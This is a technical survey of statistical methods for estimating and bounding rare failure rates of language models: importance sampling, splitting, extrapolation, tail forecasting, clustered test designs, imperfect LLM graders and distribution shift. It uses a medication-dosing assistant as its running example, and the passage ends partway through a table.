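In importance sampling, the tester draws prompts from a proposal distribution Q that produces violations more often than D does, then reweights the results. Suppose for simplicity that the prompt determines the answer, and let D(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of prompt x under the two distributions. Then

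p = Σ D(x)V(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · V(x).

The last expression is the mean of w(x)V(x) under Q, where w(x) = D(x)/Q(x) is the weight of prompt x. The estimator is therefore

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)V(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from Q.

Its mean is exactly p, as long as Q can produce every violating prompt that D can.

Suppose the assistant's only violations come from questions about converting doses for children. These make up one prompt in 10,000, and the assistant gets 1% of them dangerously wrong, so p is one in a million. The developer draws half of the 3,000 test prompts from ordinary traffic and half from dose-conversion questions. Such questions are about 5,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary traffic, so each violation gets a weight of about 1/5,000. The test should find about 15 violations, which give an estimate for p of 15 × (1/5,000)/3,000, or one in a million. Finding 15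 violations in ordinary traffic would take about 15 million prompts.

The variance of the estimator is

(1/n) · [Σ D(x)²V(x)/Q(x) − p²],

which is large if Q rarely picks a violating prompt that is fairly common under D. The ideal proposal is Q*(x) = D(x)V(x)/p. It picks only violating prompts, each with weight p, so the variance is zero and a single draw gives the right answer. But a tester who could construct Q* would already know p and every prompt that causes a violation.

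### When the proposal misses a failure

Suppose the assistant also gives dangerous doses in answer to some questions about pets' medicines, and that these violations make up one prompt in 100,000. The true p is then 11 in a million. Only the half of the test drawn from ordinary traffic can include these prompts, and 98.5% of the time it contains none of them. The estimate then stays near one in a million, about one-eleventh of the true rate. In the remaining tests, a single such prompt, with a weight of 2, raises the estimate to about 0.07%. The estimate is correct on average over all possible tests, but almost every individual test is far off. The standard error does not reflect this error, because it is calculated only from the violations that the test found. If the proposal misses every kind of failure, the estimate is exactly zero.

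A valid upper bound is still possible. If the proposal includes a fixed share λ of ordinary traffic, no weight can exceed 1/λ, so the empirical Bernstein and betting bounds apply. But without assumptions about where violations lie, a test that finds none can't give a 95% upper limit below about 3/n, the limit from ordinary sampling. Whatever Q is, some set of prompts with total probability m under D has probability at most m under Q, because both distributions add up to 1. If all the violations are in that set, a test using Q misses them at least as often as an ordinary test would. For the half-and-half proposal, the limit can't go below 6/n, or 0.20% for 3,000 prompts, which is twice the ordinary limit.

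A lower limit on p is easier to obtain. The estimate is never negative and its mean is p, so by Markov's inequality it reaches p/δ with probability at most δ. An estimate of one in a million shows with 95% confidence that p is at least one in 20 million.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to answers instead of prompts. They fix a prompt and estimate the probability that the model's answer is harmful. To do this, they sample answers from a variant of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant.

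They first measured how much ordinary testing misses. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each request, they compared the greedy answer (temperature 0) with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
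| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judging model decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes can inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful one.

Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, 500 samples were enough. However, the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer among the 10,000 ordinary ones, so it supports the method for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, but not for much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² it gave for Phi-4 on one request. The tester also needs access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors of commercial models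 don't have.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the probability is also low for similar prompts.

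### Learning a proposal from failures

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompts. The researchers replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with blanks, then filled the blanks in about 100,000 ways per problem. A model failed on a prompt if the majority vote over several of its answers was wrong.

The failures clustered on particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues also give examples in which a single value accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's.

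To exploit this, they used the cross-entropy method, which learns a proposal in rounds:

1. Draw problems from the current proposal, which at first is the original distribution.
2. Keep the problems that the model fails, each with weight D(x)/Q(x).
3. For each blank, calculate what weighted share of the failures each value accounts for.
4. Move the proposal's probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares, and start the next round.

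After ten rounds, they mixed the learned proposal with 10% to 50% of the original distribution, a precaution called defensive sampling, and estimated the failure rate.

The largest saving was for Gemini on one problem with 16 votes, where ordinary sampling needed 156 times as many test problems to reach the same interval width. With four votes, that factor fell to 1.1. Voting removes many of the random errors, and the errors that remain are more concentrated. With the most votes and 10% defensive sampling, the median saving over 17 combinations of model and problem was a factor of 4.6, and one combination showed no saving.

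Even these figures are somewhat too favorable. The intervals rely on a normal approximation, and Kim and colleagues reported only settings in which the nominal 99% intervals had contained the true rate in 98% to 100% of repetitions. They could check this because they had already run the models on all versions of each problem. A developer who uses importance sampling because exhaustive testing is too expensive can't make that check.

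The method also needs failures to learn from. For combinations with no failures in a million samples, Kim and colleagues used the exact binomial interval instead, with an upper limit of 0.00053%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that learning to find a rare event is itself a rare-event problem, because ordinary runs produce an event of probability μ only about once in 1/μ attempts. If the assistant's p is one in a million, ten rounds of 3,000 prompts have a 97% chance of containing no violations, in which case the proposal never changes.

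### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. The tester chooses a score s(x) that should rise as an input gets closer to causing a failure, and a series of levels, the last of which marks failure itself. With nine levels,

p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ L₉ | s ≥ L₈].

If each of the nine factors is 1/10, then p is 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 independent samples for each factor, or 9,000 in all, the relative standard error is about 28%. Ordinary sampling would need about 12 billion samples to reach the same error.

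In practice the samples are not fully independent. The algorithm starts with a random population, discards the members below the first level and copies the survivors. It then makes small random changes to the copies, designed so that the population still follows the original distribution restricted to scores above that level. It repeats this for each level in turn. Unless the algorithm makes many changes, copies of the same survivor remain similar, and this similarity increases the error.

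For the assistant, the score could be the recommended dose divided by the largest safe dose. This works if the prompts that elicit nearly excessive doses resemble those that elicit dangerous ones. It can fail if the assistant sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. The prompts that trigger this mistake may involve tiny doses, so the algorithm would discard them at the first level and its estimate would be too low, however many samples the later levels used.

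*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a form of splitting called subset simulation to estimate how often a model's responses exceed a given severity. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to partly written answers. The method samples only from the original model, so it needs no separate proposal model, and it periodically shifts its sampling toward the partial answers that look most likely to lead to harm.

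Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, run splitting on a model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output. Activations vary continuously, so they are easier to change slightly than text, which is made of discrete tokens. The rare event is that a chosen token becomes the model's top prediction on a random input. The score is the chosen token's margin over the highest-rated other token, and it is negative as long as the other token is rated higher.

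Parulekar and Liu generate activations by sampling from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to the activations that random inputs produce. The estimate is therefore a probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one. Some of the sampled activations may also not correspond to any text. For these reasons, they describe the method as empirical risk estimation, not formal safety certification.

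### Extrapolation from activations

Parulekar and Liu used a benchmark that Wu and Hilton introduced in 2024. It has three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random tokens. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton selected 256 target tokens whose probability of being the top prediction was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, so few that ordinary sampling would almost always return zero.

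One method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), does not need to find an input that triggers the target token. It records the model's activations on 65,536 random inputs and splits each one into two parts, a and b, where a lies along a direction that favours the target. It then combines every a with every b to make 4.3 billion synthetic samples. The estimate is the share of these for which the model would output the target token.

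QLD assumes that a and b are independent, but the way it splits the activations only makes them uncorrelated. For example, if the highest values of a always occur with values of b that suppress the target, the synthetic samples will include wins that no real input produces, and the estimate will be too high. The opposite pattern would make it too low.

In the 2024 results, two importance-sampling methods that search for triggering inputs performed best, followed by QLD. A method that fits a normal distribution barely beat guessing the same constant for every token. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, yet the probability of that hash is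 easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Later work by Parulekar and Liu changed the ranking. They found that the importance-sampling methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The original scoring had reduced the effect of these zeros by using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know, to fit a correction to each method's estimates. Parulekar and Liu replaced it with a score that can handle zeros. When this score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, their splitting method beat QLD and both importance-sampling methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model.

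QLD beat splitting when underestimates counted much more heavily than overestimates, because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Overestimating is the safer error when setting a limit on failures. But this tendency was only observed on a benchmark of small models and random tokens, and QLD is not guaranteed to overestimate another model's failure rate.

The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the 2024 benchmark, has since concentrated on estimating a network's behaviour without running samples through it. In *Competing with sampling*, the organisation describes how it made outperforming random sampling its main goal in 2025. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) outperformed random sampling for simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm starts from the known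 distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its mean, variances, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants.

The algorithm was tested on estimating the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold, in networks 256 units wide. With about as much computation as 5,700 ordinary samples, it had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. It still outperformed every alternative at probabilities down to about two in 100 million. In theory, its error is small on average over networks with random weights, but this doesn't guarantee a small error for any particular network, and trained weights are far from random.

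Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes monitoring a model's training for structure as it forms, then using that structure to improve the estimate of how often the model would fail catastrophically. By its account, researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this second step, and the estimators typically chain together many heuristic assumptions. Such an estimate has no error level δ, because its accuracy depends on whether the assumptions are true rather than on which random sample was drawn.

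### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the violation rate r(x) for each prompt x in a small set. They use these rates to forecast the highest r(x) in a much larger set.

They first convert each r into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln r), which rises with r. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores

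ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an r of at least e⁻²⁰ (two in a billion), and one in 1,000 has an r of at least e⁻¹⁰ (about one in 22,000). On the fitted line, the exponent halves each time the prompt becomes ten times rarer. The forecast is then that one prompt in 10,000 has an r of at least e⁻⁵ (0.7%), and one in 100,000 has an r of at least e⁻²·⁵ (8%).

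The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest r among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. r was usually calculated as the probability of one specific harmful answer, to save computation.

| | Tail fit | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
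| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The tail fit was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than one order of magnitude must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling to measure how often answers contained useful instructions, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

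A forecast that was too low 34% of the time can't serve as a 95% upper limit. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates that a tester could use to add a suitable margin. They also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and only for prompts from the same distribution.

The method relies on the tail of scores keeping the same shape beyond the sample. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 always elicits a dangerous dose because of a separate fault in the assistant. A set of 1,000 prompts will contain no such prompt 98% of the time, and the fault then can't be detected from the ten highest scores.

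Measuring r for every prompt takes a lot of compute, and importance sampling can reduce the amount. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest r among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts. Predicting the highest r among entirely new requests would be harder.

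### Assumptions in place of samples

Each method saves samples by assuming something that a clean test can't confirm.

| Method | Assumption | Likely error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The proposal reaches every important kind of failure | Too low, often zero |
| Multilevel splitting | The score rises on the way to every important kind of failure | Too low |
| Activation extrapolation | Parts of the activations are independent, or their distribution has a known form | Too high or too low |
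| Extreme-value forecast | The tail keeps the shape of the highest observed scores | Too high or too low |

Importance sampling and splitting over prompts can find real violations, which the developer can verify and fix even if the estimate of p is poor. If they find none, the 95% upper limit is still the 0.10% from the original 3,000 prompts.

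## Correlated tests and imperfect graders

The limit of 0.10% for 3,000 clean prompts assumes that the prompts are independent and that the grader flags every dangerous dose. If testers write the prompts from templates, or a language model does the grading, the same clean record supports only a weaker limit.

### Prompts from shared templates

Suppose the developer's testers wrote 300 templates instead of sampling logged traffic, and filled in each one at random ten times. One template might be a question about how much medicine to give a child, with the medicine and the child's weight left blank. The ten results from one template tend to agree, so they carry less information than ten unrelated results.

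Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance in the results that lies between clusters (here, templates) and not within them. It is 0 if prompts from one template are no more alike than prompts from different templates, and 1 if all ten always give the same result. For clusters of size m, clustering multiplies the variance of the observed violation rate by the design effect,

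1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Leslie Kish introduced this measure for population surveys in 1965. When clusters differ in size, the average size is a reasonable substitute for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*.

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 3,000/5.5 = 545 independent ones, so with no observed failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.55%.

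This is an approximation, because the design effect describes a variance, which doesn't determine the probability of a clean record. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula and recommends, among other options, a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own violation rate drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5, that model gives a limit of 0.34%. If violations came only from templates that fail half the time, ρ would again be about 0.5, but the limit would be 0.50%. The 0.55% limit is slightly cautious in both cases, if ρ is in fact 0.5.

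When no test fails, the developer can't estimate ρ, the correlation between results from the same template, because there is no variance to split into between-template and within-template parts. The developer has to take ρ from another model or guess it. If ρ were 0.9, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.9%.

The developer can avoid the problem by counting each template as one trial, as with repeated answers to one prompt. If none of the 300 templates produces a violation, the limit is 0.99%, whatever ρ is. The testers have to draw the templates independently from the distribution they want to make a claim about. Filling in 3,000 different templates once each would bring the limit back to 0.10%.

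### Clustered errors in practice

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language-model testing. The method adds to the usual variance the products of deviations for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × [the sum, over pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster, of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. If questions in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

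Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages, and 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H. Miller recommended reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

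The clustered standard error formula suits accuracy scores but not safety tests with no observed failures, where it gives zero, just like the ordinary formula. Bowyer and colleagues also found that on small benchmarks, clustered intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size they tried, but they had simulated the data from that same model, which favours it.

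Some later work reports the correlation directly. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a benchmark on industrial maintenance that generates an average of 45 questions from each rule. The correlation within rules averaged 0.90 across 30 models, for a design effect of about 40, so the benchmark was equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, which made the answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend mixed models, which estimate how much of the variation comes from each source.

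None of the nine public safety disclosures that Kaur reviewed reports how its results depend on one another. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a harmful answer on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. It could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the violation rate per answer is between 0.24% and 1.2%.

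### A grader that misses violations

Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the probability that it flags an answer that really is a violation. Let f be its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags an answer that is not. The share of all answers that it flags is then

q = sp + f(1 − p).

The last term is never negative, so q is at least sp, and therefore p ≤ q/s. The tester knows neither q nor s exactly, but can replace q with an upper confidence limit and s with a lower one:

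p ≤ (upper limit on q)/(lower limit on s).

Either limit could be wrong, so by the union bound their error levels must add up to no more than δ. The result is informative only if the upper limit on q is below the lower limit on s, because otherwise the ratio is 1 or more.

If the developer knew that s = 0.8, no flags in 3,000 answers would give a limit of 0.0998%/0.8, or 0.125%. In practice they have to estimate s by giving the grader answers that people have confirmed as violations. If they split δ equally, with 2.5% each for the limits on q and s, the upper limit on q is 0.123%, and the limit on p depends on how many confirmed violations they have.

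| Confirmed violations | Caught by the grader | Lower limit on s | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.28% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.56 | 0.22% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 | 0.17% |
| 500 | 400 | 0.76 | 0.16% |

About 100 violations are enough for most of the benefit, but if p is 0.1%, people would have to read about 100,000 random answers to find that many. Reading 3,000 and finding none would give a limit of 0.10% without any grader. The developer therefore has to collect violations elsewhere, for instance from older models or by having experts write them, and assume that the grader catches the assistant's own violations equally often. Violations that the grader found can't show how often it catches violations, because it caught all of them by definition.

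False alarms loosen the upper limit but don't invalidate it. With f = 0.5%, the grader would flag about 15 of 3,000 answers from an assistant that never fails. Treating all 15 as violations, and using the lower limit of 0.71 on s, gives an upper limit of about 1.2%. People can correct for this with little work by reading the 15 flagged answers. If none is a real violation, the number of confirmed flags is zero and the limit returns to 0.17%. Reading only the flagged answers doesn't show how many violations the grader missed.

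### Combining human and machine labels

The developer could also subtract the false alarms statistically. Solving the equation for q gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f),

a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add confidence intervals that allow for errors in all three estimates. They simulated a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 machine labels and 200 human ones. The uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected one did so about 95% of the time.

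A valid correction may still be a poor use of human labels. Lee and colleagues compared it with estimating the rate directly from the same human labels, without the grader. The correction was not worthwhile with any of seven grading models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, but it was with GPT-4.1-mini on the AlpacaEval benchmark. They also derived a formula for how accurate a grader must be for the correction to be worthwhile. By their formula, with unlimited machine labels, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be at least 85% accurate when half of all answers are failures, and at least 99.9% accurate when only 0.1% are.

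Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, doesn't estimate s or f. It takes the flagged rate in the large machine-labelled sample and subtracts the grader's average overcount in a smaller sample that people have also labelled:

p̂ = (flagged rate, large sample) − (flagged rate − true violation rate, human-labelled sample).

The prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is right on average however bad the grader is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the estimate's variance. When machine labels are unlimited and violations are rare, the variance is roughly the rate at which the grader and the human labels disagree, divided by the number of human labels. With human labels alone, it is roughly the violation rate p divided by the same number. PPI therefore reduces the variance only if disagreements are rarer than violations.

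If p = 0.1%, s = 0.8 and f = 0.5%, the grader disagrees with people on 0.52% of answers, and almost all of these disagreements are false alarms. PPI then needs about five times as many human labels as ignoring the grader would. Without false alarms, the disagreement rate would be 0.02%, and PPI would need only a fifth as many labels as ignoring the grader. PPI++, a refinement of PPI, gives the machine labels less weight when they are unreliable. In the example with false alarms, the best weight is about 0.14, which saves 11% of the human labels needed without the grader.

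Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. But Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased if violations are more common in the human-labelled sample than in the test, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction isn't, as long as s and f are the same in both. This matters when violations are rare, because a developer then has to add violations to the labelled sample to estimate s.

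Feng, Shen and colleagues (*Noisy but Valid*, 2026) turn the correction into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerance. They estimate s and f from human labels, calculate the flagged rate of a model exactly at the tolerance, and set the threshold below that rate to allow for the uncertainty in all the estimates. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, the rate of wrongly certifying a bad model stayed around the intended 5%. PPI usually certified more of the good models than their test did.

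Their main simulation used a tolerance of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels. At a tolerance of 0.1%, with s = 0.8, f = 0.5% and 100 human-labelled safe answers, the formula gives a threshold below zero, so no model could pass. Even with unlimited machine labels, people would have to label about 21,000 safe answers before a model that never fails had an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues say their error control holds in finite samples, but their theorem adds a term of unspecified size that shrinks only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a remedy.

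In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict s and f to plausible ranges estimated from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped answers by the grader's confidence. The method lowers variance but introduces some bias, so it is better suited to estimating p than to guaranteeing a limit on it.

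Methods of this kind need human labels unless they assume something about s, because only people can find a kind of violation that the grader never flags. Without such an assumption, if people label h answers and find no violations, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate can't be below about 3/h, however many answers the grader has checked.

### Blind spots that graders share

Asking the same grader again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item for 21 combinations of model and prompt. The ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

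Using graders from several companies helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Errors by two models had an average correlation of 0.39. Applying the design effect to models instead of prompts, the nine votes are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

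Some of these errors may reflect real ambiguity, since a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. But item difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent votes would have achieved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialised decision models, a different kind of grader. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

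The worst case for a safety test is a grader that shares mistakes with the assistant. For example, both may have learned the same wrong conversion between two units, so the assistant gives a dangerous dose and the grader approves it. Suppose the true violation rate p is 0.5% and this shared mistake causes nine-tenths of the violations. If the grader catches none of those and 80% of the rest, its actual sensitivity is 0.08. A developer who measured a sensitivity of s = 0.8 on another model's violations would have a 30% chance of seeing no flags in 3,000 answers. The developer would then report an upper limit on p of 0.125%, a quarter of the true rate.

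A larger test makes this worse. With 300,000 prompts, the grader would flag about 120 answers, and dividing the upper limit on the flagged rate by 0.8 would give about 0.06%, less than an eighth of the true rate. Adding prompts makes the estimate of the flagged rate more precise but doesn't correct the error in s.

To detect a shared mistake, the developer needs a check that doesn't depend on what the two models have learned. A pharmacist could read a random sample of the assistant's answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, or a program could compare each dose with an official table. Better statistics can't replace such a check. Kohli cites a 2025 theorem by Dorner and colleagues that if the grader is no more capable than the tested model, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

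## Deployment inputs that differ from the test inputs

The developer's limit of 0.10% holds for D, the month of traffic that supplied the 3,000 prompts. After release, the assistant answers prompts from a different distribution, D′, where its violation probability is p′. More prompts from D would tighten the limit on p but give no information about the gap between p and p′. To bound that gap, the developer needs a limit on how far D′ can be from D.

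### Two transfer rules

Suppose only the mix of prompts changes, so the probability r(x) of a violation on each prompt x stays the same. If no prompt becomes more than B times as likely, then D′(x) ≤ B · D(x) for every x, and

p′ = Σ D′(x)r(x) ≤ B · Σ D(x)r(x) = Bp.

With B = 5, an upper limit of 0.1% on p gives an upper limit of 0.5% on p′. In the worst case, every prompt that causes a violation is five times as common in deployment as in testing.

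A different rule uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of prompts. Suppose this distance is at most t. Since r(x) is never above 1,

p′ − p = Σ [D′(x) − D(x)]r(x) ≤ [the sum of D′(x) − D(x) over prompts that become more likely] ≤ t.

With t = 2%, a limit of 0.1% becomes 2.1%, because in the worst case 2% of traffic changes from prompts the assistant handles safely to prompts on which it always fails.

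The density ratio B works well when deployment greatly changes the proportions of prompts that already occur in D. With B = 5, the total variation distance t can be as high as 80%, yet the limit on p′ is still 0.5%. But one kind of prompt that never occurs in D makes B infinite, while raising t by at most its share of traffic.

Extra testing on D can restore the 0.1% limit only under the density-ratio rule. If B = 5, the developer needs about 15,000 prompts without a failure instead of 3,000. If they know only that t = 2%, no number of prompts brings the limit below 2%. *MMLA* (2026), which proposes a learning architecture, proves the total-variation rule and a version for comparing two options, where the difference between them can change by up to 2t. With t = 2%, an assistant that looked almost four percentage points safer than another on D could be less safe in use.

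*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the total-variation rule to language models that answer some problems and decline others. Its bound, like the one in *Conformal Policy Control*, holds only on average over calibration samples.

### Why B and t are hard to certify

Before release, the developer has no prompts from D′ to compare with D. Even afterwards, comparing them is difficult because almost every prompt is unique. Suppose D spreads its probability evenly over a trillion prompts, and D′ includes only a random half of them, each with twice the probability. The total variation distance is 50%, but samples of 3,000 from each distribution would almost certainly have no prompt in common, and the same is true of two samples from D. To detect the change, the developer has to assume something about which prompts become more common together.

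Grouping prompts by topic is one such assumption, but it can hide the change that matters. Questions about medicines might make up 1% of traffic in both months while users switch from milligrams to micrograms, two units the assistant confuses. Comparing topics would show no difference. In general, differences between groups give only lower limits on B and t, and the transfer rules require upper limits.

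B is also hard to estimate when some kinds of prompt are rare. If a kind of prompt rises from one in 100,000 in D to one in 1,000 in deployment, then B is at least 100. But a sample of 3,000 prompts from D has a 97% chance of containing none of that kind, so the developer probably can't tell how rare it was. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) requires the designer either to fix the size of the shift in advance or to supply a valid upper confidence limit on it.

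Both rules also assume that r(x) doesn't change, a condition that statisticians call covariate shift. If a regulator lowers the maximum safe dose of a drug, answers that were safe last month become violations even if users ask the same questions. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) constructs two situations with identical inputs but different failure rates. However many inputs the tester sees, they can't tell the two apart without labelled outcomes.

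### Reweighting and robust validation

If the developer knows the ratio w(x) = D′(x)/D(x) for every test prompt, they can estimate p′ by weighting each test result by w(x), as in importance sampling. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for this approach when the ratio and its maximum are known. Estimating the ratio introduces additional error.

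Weighting usually helps little when the test found no violations. The developer could keep each test prompt with probability w(x)/B, which leaves a random sample from D′. With B = 5, about 600 of the 3,000 prompts remain, and finding no violations among 600 gives a limit of 0.50%. The density-ratio rule gives the same limit without requiring the individual ratios.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested such repairs on a system that can accept or decline requests. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the share of accepted requests that the old policy handled correctly fell to 75%. Reweighting with the exact ratios restored it to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests. When outcomes changed for the same inputs, reweighting had no effect because all the ratios were 1. Recalibrating with fresh labels corrected for a 5% change of this type but cut the number of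 accepted requests roughly in half. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system declined every request.

Robust validation protects against a set of possible distributions instead of one known D′. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) construct prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one with a stated probability. Their sets keep almost exactly that probability for every distribution whose f-divergence from the original is within a chosen limit. The f-divergences are a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, including relative entropy and total variation.

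The same idea applies to a violation probability. If the relative entropy of D′ from D is at most ρ, then KL(p′‖p) is also at most ρ, because sorting prompts into violations and non-violations can't increase relative entropy. With ρ = 0.01, an upper bound of 0.1% on p becomes one of about 0.82% on p′. The developer still has to choose ρ. Cauchois and colleagues estimate the size of future shifts from data, which works only if the data contain similar shifts.

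### Thresholds reused on new questions

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested systems that answer a question if the model's stated confidence is high enough and otherwise pass it to a person. For each combination of 11 small models and two question sets, Shen used 200 questions to look for a confidence threshold with a certified error rate of at most 20% among the answered questions. Shen certified the error rates using the Clopper–Pearson bound with a union bound over the possible thresholds, and found a certifiable threshold for only three of the 22 combinations.

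Shen then applied thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, to TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models.

| Model | Certificate on ARC | TruthfulQA questions answered | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | yes | 99.8% | 21.3% |
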